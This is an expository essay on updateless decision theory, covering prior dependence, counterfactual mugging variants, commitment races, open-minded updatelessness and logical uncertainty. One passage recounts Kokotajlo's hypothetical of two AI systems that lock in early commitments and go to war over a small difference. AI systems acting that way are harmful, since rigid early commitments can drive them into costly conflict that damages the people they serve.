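Even with unlimited time to compare policies, a UDT agent needs a prior to compare them by. The arguments so far rely on a prior without justifying it, and in most of them it gives heads and tails even odds. An updating agent also starts with a prior, but evidence can gradually outweigh a poor one. A UDT agent keeps judging its policy by the prior it started with, so some mistakes in the prior are never corrected.

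Suppose two updating agents watch a coin. One starts as if it had seen nine heads and one tail, the other as if it had seen one head and nine tails, so they put the chance of heads at 90% and 10%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, their estimates are 509/1,010 and 501/1,010, less than one percentage point apart. Sterkenburg and de Heide cite well-known theorems on this "merger of opinion", which show that the exact prior does not matter too much to an agent that learns by updating. A UDT agent would learn just as well here, as it did from Dai's urn. A poor prior does lasting harm only when the agent's response to one observation affects what it gets in worlds where it observes something else.

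Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) imagines a prior that gives the agent a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. If Lizard World has prior probability ℓ and the reward is R dollars, a UDT agent on Earth refuses Omega whenever

ℓ × R > (1 − ℓ) × 4,950

At even odds, any reward above $4,950 is enough. At one in a million, the reward must be about $5 billion. Neither side of the inequality changes even if the agent has spent its whole life on Earth. Other lizards might reward an agent for never opening an umbrella on Earth. An updating agent ignores them once it sees that it is on Earth, but a UDT agent whose prior gives them enough weight won't open an umbrella there even when it rains.

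A narrower prior would leave the lizards out, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in. Lizards with opposite tastes might cancel out, but only if the prior happens to balance them. Demski concludes that UDT solves counterfactual mugging only under the unstated assumption that nothing else in the prior interferes.

### The same coin every week

Demski's second case needs no lizards. Omega asks for $100 after heads, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same offer, based on the same toss, and it will keep returning every week for ever. After tails, it would have paid $10,000 in every week in which it predicted payment. (Demski swaps heads and tails.)

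Under the prior, each week's payment is still worth $4,950, no matter how many weeks have passed. If the agent values each week 1% less than the week before, paying for ever is worth $495,000, stopping after a hundred weeks is worth about $314,000, and never paying is worth nothing. So a UDT agent never stops paying. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000, even though it has known all along that the coin fell heads.

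Demski expects many readers who would pay Omega in the first week to feel foolish if they are still paying in the hundredth. An updating agent refuses from the start and a UDT agent pays forever, so neither theory fits this intuition. *Eventual Learning*, a rule Demski formulates without fully endorsing, falls between them. The agent follows UDT, but it updates its prior on each observation after a delay. With a ten-week delay, it pays Omega ten times and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would always pay, because its prior would never include the latest toss. An agent with this delay would also ignore the lizards after ten weeks on Earth.

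The delay costs the agent money. Before the toss, paying ten times is worth about $47,000, so the agent would give up to $448,000 for a device that made it pay forever. Demski also suggests keeping UDT but using only priors under which no such link between worlds lasts indefinitely. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that this advises people to be deluded, unless reality also rules out such links. Demski concedes that reality does not rule them out.

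Scott Garrabrant and another researcher suggested to Demski that the versions of the agent in the heads and tails worlds might bargain over how often to pay. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent starts with $500 in each world, and the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
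| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. This calculation assumes that each side would be left with nothing if they failed to agree. But each would actually keep its $500, so the agent in the heads world would have no reason to accept any deal. Demski partly acknowledges this by noting that the mugged side simply loses. An ordinary UDT agent would also pay exactly twice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth, since maximising an average of logarithms is the same as maximising a product. The example may therefore show only that people should be more careful with money when they have little left.

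### When an updateless agent follows the evidence

A UDT agent sometimes uses evidence about a coin. In a variant by Demski and colleagues, Omega asks for $10 after heads and offers $100 after tails. The coin has a bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

Suppose that, after tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done after heads *given the demonstration it saw*. If h is the chance of heads in the light of that demonstration, paying is worth

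100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

so the best policy is to pay when h is below 10/11 and refuse when it is above. With every bias equally likely at first, k heads in n tosses make the chance of another head (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Demonstration | Chance of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | 1/2 | $45.00 |
| 8 heads in 8 tosses | 9/10 | $1.00 |
| 9 heads in 9 tosses | 10/11 | $0.00 |
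| 10 heads in 10 tosses | 11/12 | −$0.83 |

Now suppose Omega ignores the actual demonstration. After tails, it pays 100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying after heads, averaged over every demonstration the agent might have seen. Let P(e, heads) be the prior probability of demonstration e followed by heads. Paying after e costs 10 × P(e, heads) in expectation. Half of all final tosses are heads, so e has weight 2 × P(e, heads) in the average, and paying after e gains ½ × 100 × 2 × P(e, heads) = 100 × P(e, heads). The gain is ten times the cost for every e, so the agent should pay even after ten heads in a row.

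In both versions, the agent updates on the demonstration exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues generalise this by splitting expected utility into one term for each observation o:

E[u | a] = Σ_o P(o | a) × E[u | a, o]

Here a is the agent's response to one particular observation, o₁. If the choice of a has a negligible effect on the probability of each observation, and on expected utility after every observation other than o₁, then the other terms are the same for every action, so the agent can drop them and rank its actions by E[u | a, o₁], just as an updating agent would.

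Demski's imaginary critic takes this as a defence of UDT, because the agent departs from updating only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is not necessarily a good one. The lizards meet the condition for departing from updating, since the agent's choice on Earth changes their reward.

### Races to commit

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that lasting mistakes are especially likely when agents deal with one another. An agent that fixes its prior today leaves out whatever it has not yet thought of, which could be a great deal because other agents' strategies are complicated. If it waits and learns more, other agents can exploit it. It can't avoid both problems by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision didn't depend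 on what it had learned, the agent would be updateless.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes where this pressure leads. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Suppose winning is worth 0, swerving while the other dares is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other can still steer. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to daring, committing is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, while waiting and then having to swerve is worth −1. Both therefore commit, and both get −10. With a little more thought, each might have realized that the other was reasoning the same way, but thinking longer seemed likely to make them lose.

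In Kokotajlo's other example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullying. They adopt slightly different definitions of a fair share, meet years later, and go to war over the difference. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, which Demski published the same year, traces such failures to the lack of a shared prior. The different selves of one UDT agent coordinate because they all judge by the same prior, but two separate agents have no reason to start from the same one. They are also in "a race to make the most uninformed decision," because each wants to settle its policy before looking at the other.

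Several readers of Soto's post thought that updateless agents should be able to avoid such races. One suggested resisting a bully just enough to make bullying worse than taking turns at swerving, which would give each driver an average of −0.5 if they could agree to it. When a driver dares with probability s against a bully, the bully averages −10s, so s must be above 5%. At 5%, the resisting driver averages 0.45 less than by always swerving. Soto finds the idea attractive but doubts that it settles anything, because the other driver may have a different notion of fairness and a policy of punishing this one.

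Another reader asked how there could be a race, since each agent's program already fixes what it will do. Soto replied that each agent doesn't know its own answer in advance, and may believe that how it reasons will affect how the other reasons. A third reader thought the problem lay in game theory, where no strategy is best regardless of who else is playing. Soto largely agreed, and added that practical remedies might work well in the situations real agents face. But Soto puts the chance below 50% that most superintelligent AI systems will reach the same high degree of updatelessness and cooperate without such races.

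Updating does not solve the problem, because a driver who always responds to what the other driver has done will lose to anyone who commits first. Soto suggests that agents that bet everything on their prior may go broke, like gamblers who maximise their expected wealth, while agents that update may survive but lose much of what they have to bullies. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Revising the prior

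An agent might reduce the danger by treating its prior as open to correction. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents that have never thought of a possibility, rather than those that have only given it too little weight. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps its policy when it thinks of a new possibility. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior.

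In this version of Chicken, a predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she makes her own. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would answer a dare with a dare, while a crazy one always dares. Let c be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's response to a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | It swerves: 0 | Crash: −10 | −10c |
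| Swerve | It dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if c is above one tenth. Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to dare, and then the predictor dares. If she is closed-minded, she dares too. If she is open-minded, she corrects her prior without updating on the predictor's move. If she decides that she should have given the two types equal weight, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves. If she decides that c should have been one in twenty, she still dares, even though only a crazy predictor would have dared against such a policy and she is about to crash.

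A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If it foresees that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent whose awareness can grow is always both safe from such exploitation and optimal by its revised prior. They prefer optimality, because an Alice who thinks that c should have been one half ought to accept being bullied sometimes to avoid crashing half the time.

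This does make the agent somewhat less stable. Suppose Alice suspects that she will one day revise her prior, and that someone might provoke the revision to gain an advantage. She may then want, judging by her present prior, to bind herself to her present policy. Macé and colleagues think she would want this only if being open-minded takes more computation, if she expects to acquire beliefs or values she now rejects, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. The last condition is likely to hold in a commitment race, where a fixed policy is easier to predict and so deters more. The stability theorems for UDT do not apply here, because they compare policies by a single prior throughout.

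A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent loses nothing when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. That is true, but the agent's earlier self would have judged the policy by the earlier prior. An open-minded agent keeps its policy when it learns which of the possibilities it had considered is true, but may change it when it thinks of new ones.

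*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that agents should want to change in this way. Suppose people know how to build a UDT agent with exactly the right values, but have only narrowed their own prior down to two candidates. If they gave the machine an even mixture of the two, it might do something catastrophic according to one of them. They would do better to have the machine find out which prior is theirs and use that. Demski thinks people are in the same position when it comes to themselves, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

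Alice can consider Bob's beliefs more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and can think the same of her own later beliefs. Demski gives this example in reply to the possible objection that an agent must trust its own prior because that prior is by definition its best estimate. Alice could in principle keep her prior and adopt a policy of acting on her later beliefs, but she would have to consider every form they might take, and they may be too complex for her to represent now.

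She cannot choose which revisions to make by accuracy alone. Once a coin has landed heads, the most accurate prior about that toss gives heads a probability of one, and a UDT agent with that prior refuses Omega. Open-minded updatelessness would then amount to updating. Demski would still call the toss fair if it belongs naturally to a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no other pattern that a limited reasoner could exploit. This rules out revising the probability of heads to one, but it requires a judgement about which series the toss belongs to. There is also disagreement about how to extend a prior to new possibilities. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged, but its critics point out that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an earlier proposal for open-minded updating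 loses the guarantee that the agent's beliefs will approach the truth, and they offer a variant that preserves a version of that guarantee.

### A digit of π

Priors over coin tosses concern things that could have happened. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the ten-thousandth digit of π, which could not have been different. When Omega asks for payment because the digit is even, caring about other worlds or branches gives the agent no reason to pay. An agent that pays needs some other reason to let an impossible world count.

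*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) finds a reason to pay in reflective stability. A weak program that cannot calculate the digit, but must write a stronger program that can, gives even and odd equal probability. A successor that pays is therefore worth $4,950 to it in expectation, so it will write a successor that pays even after calculating that the digit is even. The post suggests that an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who could not do the calculation. Such an agent would pay Omega, but it would still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet.

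As with coins, the argument from stability gives an agent no reason to pay if it already knows the digit and had no such creator. It is also unclear where the inheritance should stop. A sufficiently ignorant creator would be unsure that 2 + 2 = 4, and few people would give up money to benefit a world where the sum is 5.

It may not even be clear what Omega is predicting. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* notes that if the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd. It is then unclear what the agent would have done after correctly verifying that the digit was even. Omega could run a copy of the agent and feed it a false result, but then an agent that sees "even" has reason to doubt its own arithmetic. A coin flip doesn't have this problem, because the coin could have landed the other way.

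Some readers of Soto's and Demski's posts therefore prefer to be updateless about observations but to update on the results of calculations. An agent that does this never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto objects that philosophers have long doubted whether the two kinds of knowledge can be cleanly separated, and that the agent could still lose to others that remain updateless about logic. A defender of the compromise accepted that it loses some value in principle but thought muggings over logical facts would be rare.

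Ignoring a calculation can also be an advantage outside Omega's games. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) compares it to keeping secrets and playing poker. An agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not, and can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. Always taking the $10 earns $10. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 earns ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50 on average. An agent that updates on seeing a 0 takes the $10, so it never gets the reward when the bit is 1.

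### Beliefs formed too early

If the bit is an ordinary observation, a UDT agent can go back to the prior it had before seeing it. Garrabrant points out that a reasoner with limited computing power may have no such prior. *Logical induction* is the leading theory of how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade, and the prices improve as the market runs longer. According to Demski and colleagues, the early prices can be almost anything, so what such an agent would have committed to at the start is a poor guide.

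*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes running the market for a short time, choosing a policy by its prices at that point, and letting the policy use whatever the market works out later. Suppose that after one second the market gives the ten-thousandth digit a 99.9% chance of being even, for no good reason. Paying Omega then looks worth −99.9 + 10 = −$89.90, so the agent chooses to refuse. After a minute the market might have settled on 50%, and the agent would choose to pay, which is the answer UDT was designed to give. After an hour the market might have calculated the digit, and the agent would refuse again.

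The right moment to choose a policy also depends on the fact in question. An agent that waits until it knows the first thousand digits will pay Omega when the bet is on the ten-thousandth digit but not when it is on the hundredth. To pay in both cases, it must choose its policy earlier, when its other beliefs are less reliable. The proposal offers no principle for choosing the moment, which is why its author calls it a "dirty trick".

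Demski and colleagues want an agent's early beliefs to allow for what later thought might reveal. A policy chosen using those beliefs would defer to better calculations except where ignoring them would help. The agent would then treat calculations as it already treats Omega's demonstration tosses. Demski and colleagues have not found a way to construct such beliefs, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something only by thinking.
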